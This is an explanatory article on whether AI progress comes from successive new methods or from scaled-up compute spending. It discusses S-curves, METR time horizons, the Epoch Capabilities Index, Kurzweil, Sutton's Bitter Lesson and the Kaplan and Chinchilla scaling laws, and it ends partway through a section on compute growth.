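# Do AI capability gains come from new methods or from scaled-up spending?

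## What the question asks and how AI progress is measured

Particle accelerators drive protons or electrons to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. The record energy rose for decades through a series of different machines: electrostatic generators, then cyclotrons, then synchrotrons, then colliders. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, appear instead to have improved largely because developers trained them with ever more computation. Nearly all of them use one basic design, the Transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

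Both histories produce a curve that climbs for many years. The question is whether AI progress as a whole follows the accelerator's pattern, with one method after another rising, levelling off and being replaced, or whether it comes mainly from spending more on computing power, data and staff. The answer matters for forecasting because nobody can predict when an unknown method will be found, while companies announce spending plans well ahead and outsiders can check whether the money and the chips exist.

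### Performance curves, S-curves and envelopes

A performance curve plots the best value anyone has achieved on one measure of a technology against time. Analysts usually draw it on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor (as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding a fixed amount. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line, and the line flattens if growth slows.

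Many individual devices follow an S-curve: growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function,

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Well before t₀ the curve is almost exactly exponential, so its early part reveals very little about where the ceiling lies. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the staff give this as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend to their own data. With only the left-hand side to go on, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings.

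Now suppose three devices follow one another at ten-year intervals, with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 units. The envelope is the line that traces the best performance at each date. On a logarithmic scale, it is nearly straight and rises, with a slight bend wherever one device levels off and the next takes over. A method shift separates one S-curve from the next. It is a change in the basic way of doing something, as when engineers replaced the vacuum tube with the transistor, or language researchers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer.

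A single method can also yield a straight line if the resources put into it grow exponentially, so we can't tell the two histories apart from the line alone. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration in AI is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and they suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. That also requires looking at the resources used to produce the curves.

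### The inputs, and an identity that connects them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It equals the money the developer spends on the training run multiplied by price-performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Multiplying training compute by the accumulated gain in software efficiency gives effective compute:

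effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × software efficiency

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same relation in terms of growth. If spending, price-performance and software efficiency grow each year by the factors g_i, g_h and g_a, effective compute after t years is its starting value times (g_i × g_h × g_a)^t.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on a training run at 10^17 operations per dollar, which buys 10^24 FLOP. Two years later it spends $40 million, a dollar buys twice as many operations, and better software does the same job with a quarter of the compute. Training compute has risen 8-fold, to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and effective compute, which includes the software gain, has risen 4 × 2 × 4 = 32-fold, or five doublings. Spending accounts for two of those doublings, price-performance for one and software for two, so their shares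 of the growth are 40%, 20% and 40%.

The identity is true by definition, which limits what it can show. Researchers infer software efficiency by comparing how much compute different models needed for the same result, so any compute they fail to count inflates the software term. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, from its estimates of software progress. The identity also has no separate terms for researchers' salaries and the compute used in experiments, which enter indirectly by raising software efficiency.

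Progress is also hard to divide between methods and spending when a method's benefit depends on scale. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. For some methods this gain stays about the same at every model size. For a scale-dependent improvement it grows as developers use more compute, so the shares credited to the method and to spending depend on which came first. For example, a method might have a gain of 1.5 on a small model and 6 on a model with a thousand times the compute (again invented figures). A laboratory that has both the method and the larger budget is ahead by a factor of 6,000. If it adopts the method first, the method accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the budget for 4,000. If it scales up first, the budget accounts for a factor of 1,000 and the method for 6. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test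 for this effect and assumed it did not occur.

### Why capped scores produce S-curves

Most published measures of AI ability are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time because they are bounded at both ends, so a plateau near the top does not by itself show that a method is exhausted.

Fogelson and colleagues derive it from a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to compute, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and data. In its simplest form the reducible part of the error, L, falls as a power of effective compute C:

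L = A × C^(−α), with α between 0 and 1.

With the constants from Chinchilla, a widely used 2022 fit, halving the error L takes roughly 90 times the compute. Suppose a benchmark question requires the model to produce T pieces of text correctly in a row. The model's chance of getting one piece right is about e^(−L), so its chance of getting the whole answer right is about e^(−LT). If LT starts at 6 and each step multiplies compute by 90, halving the error, the scores are 0.2%, 5%, 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91%. The third step adds 25 points and the last adds 8, although neither the method nor the pace has changed.

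Chess shows the same effect. A program's win rate against humans cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, but engines can keep improving against one another as long as anyone finds better play.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the highest score to date on each major benchmark. It counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%, where it no longer separates one model from another. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that most benchmarks reach saturation within one to three years, after which test designers release a harder one. Each new curve on a chart of successive benchmarks therefore represents a new test, even though the chart can look much like one of successive accelerators.

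### Time horizon

Two measures suit long-run comparison better because they have no built-in ceiling. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, falling back on expert estimates where it lacks reliable timings. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools and able to act step by step, then makes six attempts at each task. For each model METR fits a curve linking the chance of success p to the human time t:

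log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The time horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of t at which p is one half. It measures how hard a task is for people, and the agent often finishes several times faster than they do.

Fogelson and colleagues give a simple reason why the time horizon should rise exponentially. If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each with probability ε, the longest chain it can complete half the time is about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the chain from 69 steps to about 690. If the error falls by a constant percentage each year, the time horizon grows exponentially, even as a benchmark score flattens near its maximum. Exponential growth in the time horizon is therefore not proof of a succession of new methods, just as an S-curve on a benchmark is not proof that a method has stopped producing gains.

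The trend is still a real finding. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fit does not use release dates, so nothing in the formula forces newer models onto a rising line. They are less sure that equal distances on the chart represent equal improvements. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, which makes a jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

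The task suite also limits how long a time horizon METR can measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

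ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope of the trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it, at least for tasks of this kind. The check doesn't test whether such tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred for recent models with OpenAI's internal research data and found the horizons 33 times too long at an 80% success rate.

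### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from the research group Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks on one scale. Its method assumes that every benchmark bends into an S and then works backwards from the scores to the ability underneath. Ho and colleagues suppose that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b the steepness with which scores rise. With a steepness of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the original paper there were 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models that took both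 an easy test and a hard one tie the two together, which allows comparison between models that never sat the same test. As with the time horizon, dates play no part in the fit.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth in ECI goes with exponential growth in the horizon. A single number hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which raises the index without a matching rise in general ability.

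### Shares, causes and forecasts

People arguing over methods and spending often conflate three questions: what share of past gains each input accounts for, what made those inputs grow, and what anyone can forecast.

The laboratory in the earlier example got 40% of its doublings from spending and 40% from software. Those shares would be the same if it had found the better software by running thousands of experiments on rented chips, in which case spending led to both gains. They would also be the same if investors had put up the extra $30 million only after a new method impressed them, in which case the method led to the extra spending.

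Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws this distinction in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one of the policy's thresholds is met only if progress runs at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and the plausible cause is AI doing AI research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the loop behind that worry, in which more capable models supply more research labour, and that labour produces more capable models. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow the loop.

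A trend can be easy to extend even when its cause is unclear. Ho and colleagues found that extending the ECI trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They attribute this to the spread of reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through long chains of thought before answering. A larger underestimate would count as a discontinuity, a jump above the previous trend, measured by how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. For example, if a measure has doubled every year and one new system multiplies it by eight, the jump equals three years of progress. One possible source of such jumps is an overhang, meaning resources already built up, such as chips in data centres, that a new method could use at once.

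There are three positions in this dispute. The succession view is that AI advances much as particle accelerators did, through new methods that each start a new S-curve as the previous one flattens. Defenders of scaled spending hold that most of the gain comes from fast-growing budgets for compute, data and staff, and that the choice of method makes little difference to the long-run trend. Others think the two causes can't be separated, because the inventions that matter are scale-dependent improvements, which help only once someone has spent enough to use them.

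## The case that progress comes from a succession of methods

People who hold the succession view think that every method has a ceiling, and that money buys less and less improvement as a method approaches it. Decades of progress therefore require new methods, each with a higher ceiling than the last. On this view, the scaling of large language models is one stage in a longer run of progress, much as Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, was one stage in the history of computing.

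### From envelope curves to accelerating returns

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, the American physicist Robert Ayres argued in his 1969 book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* for extending the envelope, the curve that tracks the best performance across successive machines. An engineer who knows one machine well can name the physical limits of its design, and so tends to predict a slowdown. The envelope is a better guide to the long run because it includes past replacements that specialists in the older machines did not foresee.

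Richard Foster, a director at the consultancy McKinsey, brought S-curves to company managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted performance against the effort a company had put into a technology, rather than against time as most forecasters did. On Foster's chart, spending moves a company along a curve, and only a different method moves it to a higher one. He thought established companies tend to keep spending on the old technology after its curve has flattened, while a newcomer starts on the next one. On this view, spending can drive most of the improvement in a given year while methods set the long-run limit.

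In a 1982 paper summarised in STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi argued that new methods come from technical and economic forces acting on each other. He rejected "demand-pull" theories, which treat progress as a choice among available technologies in response to the market, and "technology-push" theories, which leave out economic activity. He defined a paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a class of problems, which guides what engineers improve and which tools they use. Steady improvement within a paradigm is a trajectory, and breaks in the trend come with a new paradigm.

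The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest version of this case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He defines a paradigm as an approach to solving a problem, and argues that each paradigm gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, after which a new one lets the growth continue. In his account, computing had passed through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law described only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to continue the growth.

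Kurzweil's explanation is feedback, because each generation of technology provides better tools for building the next, as when engineers use computers to design computers. He turns this into a small model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to accumulated knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. His data showed the growth rate itself rising, so he added a third quantity, N, the money spent on computing, which also grows exponentially:

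dW/dt ∝ N × V

With that term, growth becomes double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The exponent in Kurzweil's printed solution grows only as t², but his equations do lead to the result he describes.) The model has no S-curves or changes of method, but it does have a term for spending, and it would not fit his data without that term. A defender of scaled spending could adopt the model almost unchanged, so the argument for succession has to rest on Kurzweil's historical examples.

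*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, which discusses his later book on the same theme, includes the complaint that he cherry-picked those examples and left out technologies that broke his law. The complaint is weaker because it lists no such technologies. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* warns that research on innovation is of notoriously low quality, but finds it impressive that very different methods give the same pattern: Simon Wardley's analysis of news articles, Clayton Christensen's case studies of an industry and Carlota Perez's economic history. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a test on a large sample of technologies chosen in advance, which a later section covers.

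### How a chain of S-curves makes a straight line

A simple replacement model explains why a series of devices that all level off can produce steady exponential growth. Number the devices 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each has a ceiling r times its predecessor's and reaches half its ceiling τ years after its predecessor did. All share the same steepness k. Device i then performs at

y_i(t) = K₀ × r^i / (1 + e^(−k(t − iτ))),

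where K₀ is the ceiling of device 0. (In the earlier logistic formula r was the speed of growth. Here k does that job, and r is the ratio between ceilings.)

Each curve is a copy of the one before it, moved τ years later and multiplied by r. The whole family of curves therefore looks the same after τ years, except that everything is r times higher. If E(t) is the best performance at time t, then

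E(t + τ) = r × E(t).

Growth by a factor of r every τ years is an average continuous rate of ln(r)/τ. The steepness k has dropped out.

There is one condition on k. Long before its midpoint, a device grows by a factor of about e^k each year. A successor running τ years behind is worse by a factor of e^(kτ) and better by a factor of r because of its higher ceiling. If e^(kτ) is larger than r, the successor starts out worse and overtakes later. This is the same as requiring k to exceed ln(r)/τ. If k is smaller, the successor is ahead from the beginning, the device after it is further ahead still, and no handover ever takes place. When the condition holds, the handover comes

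(1/k) × ln((e^(kτ) − r) / (r − 1))

years after the older device's midpoint.

With r = 10, τ = 6 years and k = 1, the growth rate is ln(10)/6 = 0.384, or about 47% a year, and the condition holds because k is greater than 0.384. Devices A, B and C have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and midpoints in years 0, 6 and 12. B overtakes A about 3.8 years after A's midpoint, when A has reached 98% of its ceiling and B only 10%. The best performance over time is then as follows.

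| Year | Best device | Performance | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 11.9 | 25% |
| 5 | B | 26.9 | 126% |
| 6 | B | 50.0 | 86% |
| 7 | B | 73.1 | 46% |
| 8 | B | 88.1 | 20% |
| 9 | B | 95.3 | 8% |
| 10 | C | 119 | 25% |

Performance rises exactly tenfold over the six years from year 4 to year 10. Growth falls from 126% to 8% between years 5 and 9, however, so anyone who looked only at those years might well predict the end of progress. On a logarithmic chart, the envelope climbs in rounded steps along a straight line of 47% a year. Relative to that line, its highest points are about 2.2 times its lowest. The steps are easy to miss over 24 years because performance rises 10,000-fold.

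The steepness (k) affects how stepped the line looks but not its average growth, which is 47% whether k is 3 or 0.5. With k = 3, B does not overtake A until 5.3 years after A's midpoint, and the chart has long flat stretches. With k = 0.5, B overtakes A when A has reached only 53% of its ceiling, and the line is almost straight. Spacing the devices 12 years apart instead of 6 cuts average growth to 21%.

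In the model, a succession of devices produces a smooth exponential without any growth in spending. But the model assumes that devices keep arriving on schedule with the same improvement each time, and whether they will is what a forecaster most wants to know. If C never arrives, performance stays just below 100.

### The AI version

The succession story of AI usually has about five steps. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical connections, offered an alternative to rules that people wrote by hand. They became much easier to train in the 1980s, when researchers popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Deep learning used networks with many layers, trained on graphics chips. Its breakthrough came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%,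 against 26.2% for the runner-up.

The Transformer came next, in 2017. Its predecessor, the LSTM, processes a passage one word at a time. A Transformer can process all the words in a training passage at once, so developers can spread the work over many chips. Instruction tuning followed around 2022. Developers trained language models further on examples and ratings from people so that the models would do what users asked. The fifth step is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced commercially in 2024.

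Instruction tuning provides one of the better arguments for the succession view. OpenAI reported in 2022 that human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger at 175 billion. But the raters were judging how well the models followed requests, and tuning mostly brought out abilities that the models had already picked up in earlier training, so the result is weaker evidence of gains in knowledge or skill at hard problems.

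The last two steps also fit the replacement model less well than the others. A transistor computer contains no vacuum tubes, but an instruction-tuned model is still a Transformer trained on a large body of text, with a further stage of training added, and a reasoning model adds another stage. The older method stays in use and can go on improving, so nothing has yet replaced the Transformer. Someone who holds the succession view can say that each added stage raised the limit on capability, but that is harder to check than a replacement because gains from the new stage mix with continuing gains from the old one.

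### Who expects another shift

Ilya Sutskever has done most to popularise the idea that AI now needs new methods. He co-wrote the AlexNet paper, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years, with another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

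His main reason concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel (quoted in Kellogg, 2025). He compared the goal to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but learns quickly, whereas today's models absorb an enormous amount of knowledge in training.

Sutskever later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that current methods will keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing. The replacement model is consistent with this when the individual curves are shallow. With k = 0.5, the old device is still improving by about a quarter a year when its successor overtakes it. With steeper curves, such as k = 1, it has almost stopped improving by then. Sutskever's claim is hard to test because he has not spelled out his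 alternative. According to The Decoder, he says he has ideas about more efficient learning but can no longer discuss them freely.

Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported. By late August it had raised $7 billion and might have been close to unveiling its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). This doesn't contradict Sutskever's view, because a company that bets on research still needs computers to find out which ideas work. But if the company succeeded, we couldn't tell how much was due to the idea and how much to the money.

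Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have long argued that language models are the wrong foundation. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed an alternative in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He wants systems that learn a "world model" of how situations change and use it to plan. Such a system would predict abstract features of what happens next, instead of the next piece of text as a language model does. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this at his own company.

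Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title was wrong about the following years, when the Epoch Capabilities Index continued to rise. Marcus has since described models that write and run computer code as hybrids of the kind he recommended. If he is right, a shift in method has already happened, though most developers would call the same systems language models with tools.

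Some people who expect a new method also expect it to bring abrupt change. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, forecasts a sudden takeoff, which raises the question of whether anyone can predict such jumps.

A panel convened by Stanford University partly supports the succession view. Its findings appear in the third five-yearly report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years. But it finds that scaling is now meeting limits on data and compute, which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling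 is running out of road*, reports that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase.

For the recent past, then, the panel sides with the defenders of scaled spending. Its forecast also departs from their view less than it seems to, since giving models more time to reason means paying for more computation at a later stage. The forecast is expert judgement, and judgements that a method is near its limit have a poor record. This is partly because the standard ways of fitting an S-curve tend to put the ceiling too low, as *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a 2026 Oxford thesis on energy forecasting, shows. Energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. AI's ceilings may be easier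 or harder to estimate than those of energy technologies, but anyone who says scaling is almost finished should be able to explain why the same bias does not apply.

### Which changes count as new methods?

Critics object that people choose the list of shifts after the fact. The Transformer appears on every list because it succeeded, and such shifts usually break down into smaller steps. Attention, the Transformer's central operation, had improved machine translation three years earlier. The Transformer also relied on skip connections, which let information bypass layers of a network and which other researchers had developed separately. In late 2017 researchers found smooth scaling laws in LSTMs, so predictable returns to scale did not begin with the Transformer either. A chart of the best language models' prediction error over those years shows no jump when the Transformer arrived, and at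 most a steeper slope afterwards.

Small improvements can also add up to large gains, even when none of them is a famous invention. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on the same hardware. By early 2025, contestants had cut the time 15-fold through 21 separate changes to almost every part of the process. Each change sped up training by about 14% on average.

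One reply relies on the difference between continuous and discrete search. Evolution makes small changes to a genome, and training makes small adjustments to a neural network's parameters, so a chain of slight improvements can connect very different designs. In technology, small improvements cannot turn every design into every other. The aeroplane, for example, did not come from improving carriages. A new method usually develops in a separate line of work, starts out worse than the established one, and comes into wide use when it is slightly better, so performance rises smoothly through a complete change of design. The replacement model has this feature because B passes A when the two perform equally well. A chart without a jump in 2017 is therefore compatible with a genuine change of method.

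Neural machine translation is a good example. In 2014 it worked on quite different principles from the complex hand-designed systems of the day, and it overtook them within a few years. People could see at the time that it was a different method.

This reply does not fully answer the complaint about counting. An envelope fixes only the ratio ln(r)/τ, so a tenfold improvement every six years gives the same slope as a 3.2-fold improvement every three years or a 47% improvement every year. Someone who adds attention and skip connections to the list of AI shifts gets a smaller r and a shorter τ, and the curve fits as well as before. Performance data alone therefore cannot show whether AI has had five or fifty shifts since the 1980s.

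People who credit a succession of methods can accept that progress comes from many small changes and still keep their main claim. The speedrun's hardware stayed the same, so its 15-fold gain came from better methods, however many steps it took. But accepting this weakens the comparison with particle accelerators. If improvement comes from small changes to one basic design, the trend can continue without a new paradigm, and a shortage of great inventions is no reason to expect it to stop. This view also leaves open how much developers must spend on experiments to find each change.

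## The case that progress comes from spending on scale

People who attribute AI progress to spending agree that methods have changed many times. They think these changes matter less than the resources behind them, because the most successful methods tend to be simple ones run with far more computation than before. If they are right, budgets and chip prices should predict progress better than anyone's judgement about which ideas are promising.

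### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher whose project lasts a few years treats computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, but over a slightly longer period a general method that can use the extra computation overtakes the program, and the built-in knowledge makes the program harder to scale.

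Sutton draws examples from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, statistical models that did far more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

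Sutton chose these cases himself, so they have the same weakness as Kurzweil's list of computing paradigms. They are also less direct evidence for the role of spending than its defenders sometimes suggest. Sutton mainly credits the falling price of computation, which would help a company even if its budget never grew. Search and learning are also methods, so someone who credits a succession of methods could accept every example and add only that the winning methods were the ones that could use more computing power.

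In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. Unlike GPT-2, it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen took this as evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which each component of an intelligent system will scale but researchers still have to invent the components one at a time.

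Gwern suspected that even recurrent networks, the older family that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked with enough compute, and that the Transformer mostly made training more efficient. This is about the strongest version of the case for spending, but it is a guess, and a large enough gain in efficiency can determine whether anyone can afford the experiment.

### The scaling law

The hypothesis rests on a measured pattern. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reports the loss of Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss is the usual measure of prediction error, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token, or piece of text, that actually comes next. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the loss fell along a nearly straight line as model size, data or compute increased.

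The shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is some of the best direct evidence that design details matter less than size, although every network in the comparison was a Transformer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a fuller form of the scaling law in the first section, with a floor added:

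L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent α sets how fast the excess loss, the part above L∞, falls as compute grows.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 on small Transformers, after subtracting a floor of 1.9. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−0.093) = 0.81, a cut of about 19%. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/0.093) times the compute, which is about 1,700. Suppose a model starts with a total loss of 2.9, so that its excess loss is 1.0:

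| Compute | Excess loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 2.90 | 5.5% |
| 10× | 0.81 | 2.71 | 6.7% |
| 100× | 0.65 | 2.55 | 7.8% |
| 1,000× | 0.53 | 2.43 | 8.8% |
| 1,700× | 0.50 | 2.40 | 9.1% |

The last column would reach 15% at the floor. Each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the one before and costs ten times as much.

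The exponent varies between studies. The Chinchilla constants in the first section imply 0.154, so halving the loss there took only 90 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.05, but they fitted the whole loss without a floor, and halving it on their formula would take about a million times the compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) recommends always including the floor. Even with a floor, the training text and the way it is split into tokens can change the result. Each version of the law is therefore a fit to a particular set-up, but returns diminish in all of them.

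The reason may lie partly in language itself. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette et al., 2026) cites studies in which uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the length of the preceding text, so each extra token of context helps less than the last.

The scaling law appeals to investors mainly because it lets developers estimate a large model's loss before deciding whether to build it. They train a series of small models, fit the curve, and extrapolate. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) described doing this with models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute. Few research ideas come with a comparable forecast of their results.

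### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Doubling either one doubles the bill.

Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Their larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as greater sample efficiency. With ten times the compute, their formula gave about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Laboratories followed this advice and trained several of the large models of 2020 and 2021 on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

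Researchers at DeepMind reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The floor E corresponds to L∞ above. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too little text. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when the two errors are in balance, and the fitted exponents are so close that N and D should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens should each increase about 3.2 times.

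DeepMind tested whether a smaller model trained on more text could beat its existing model, Gopher, with the same compute budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

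Later work has mostly supported Chinchilla's result and explained why Kaplan's differed. Pearce and Song point to embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their counts. The table makes up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a big one's. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.49 if they counted the table and as C^0.74 if they left it out, close to Chinchilla's and Kaplan's results respectively. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, attribute the discrepancy to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning that suited some model sizes better than others. After they corrected for these, their results also agreed with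 Chinchilla's.

The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. A firm with many users therefore has a reason to train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

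Spending also pays for the experiments that lead to better methods. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with about the same compute, so the gain counts as software progress, but DeepMind trained hundreds of models to find it. Smaller improvements take compute to find too. Ferbach and colleagues used the equivalent of about 22 years on one Nvidia H100 chip to develop an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) with a compute-equivalent gain of up to 1.4.

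### How fast the inputs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times as much. Most laboratories now keep these figures secret, so there may well have been a larger run.

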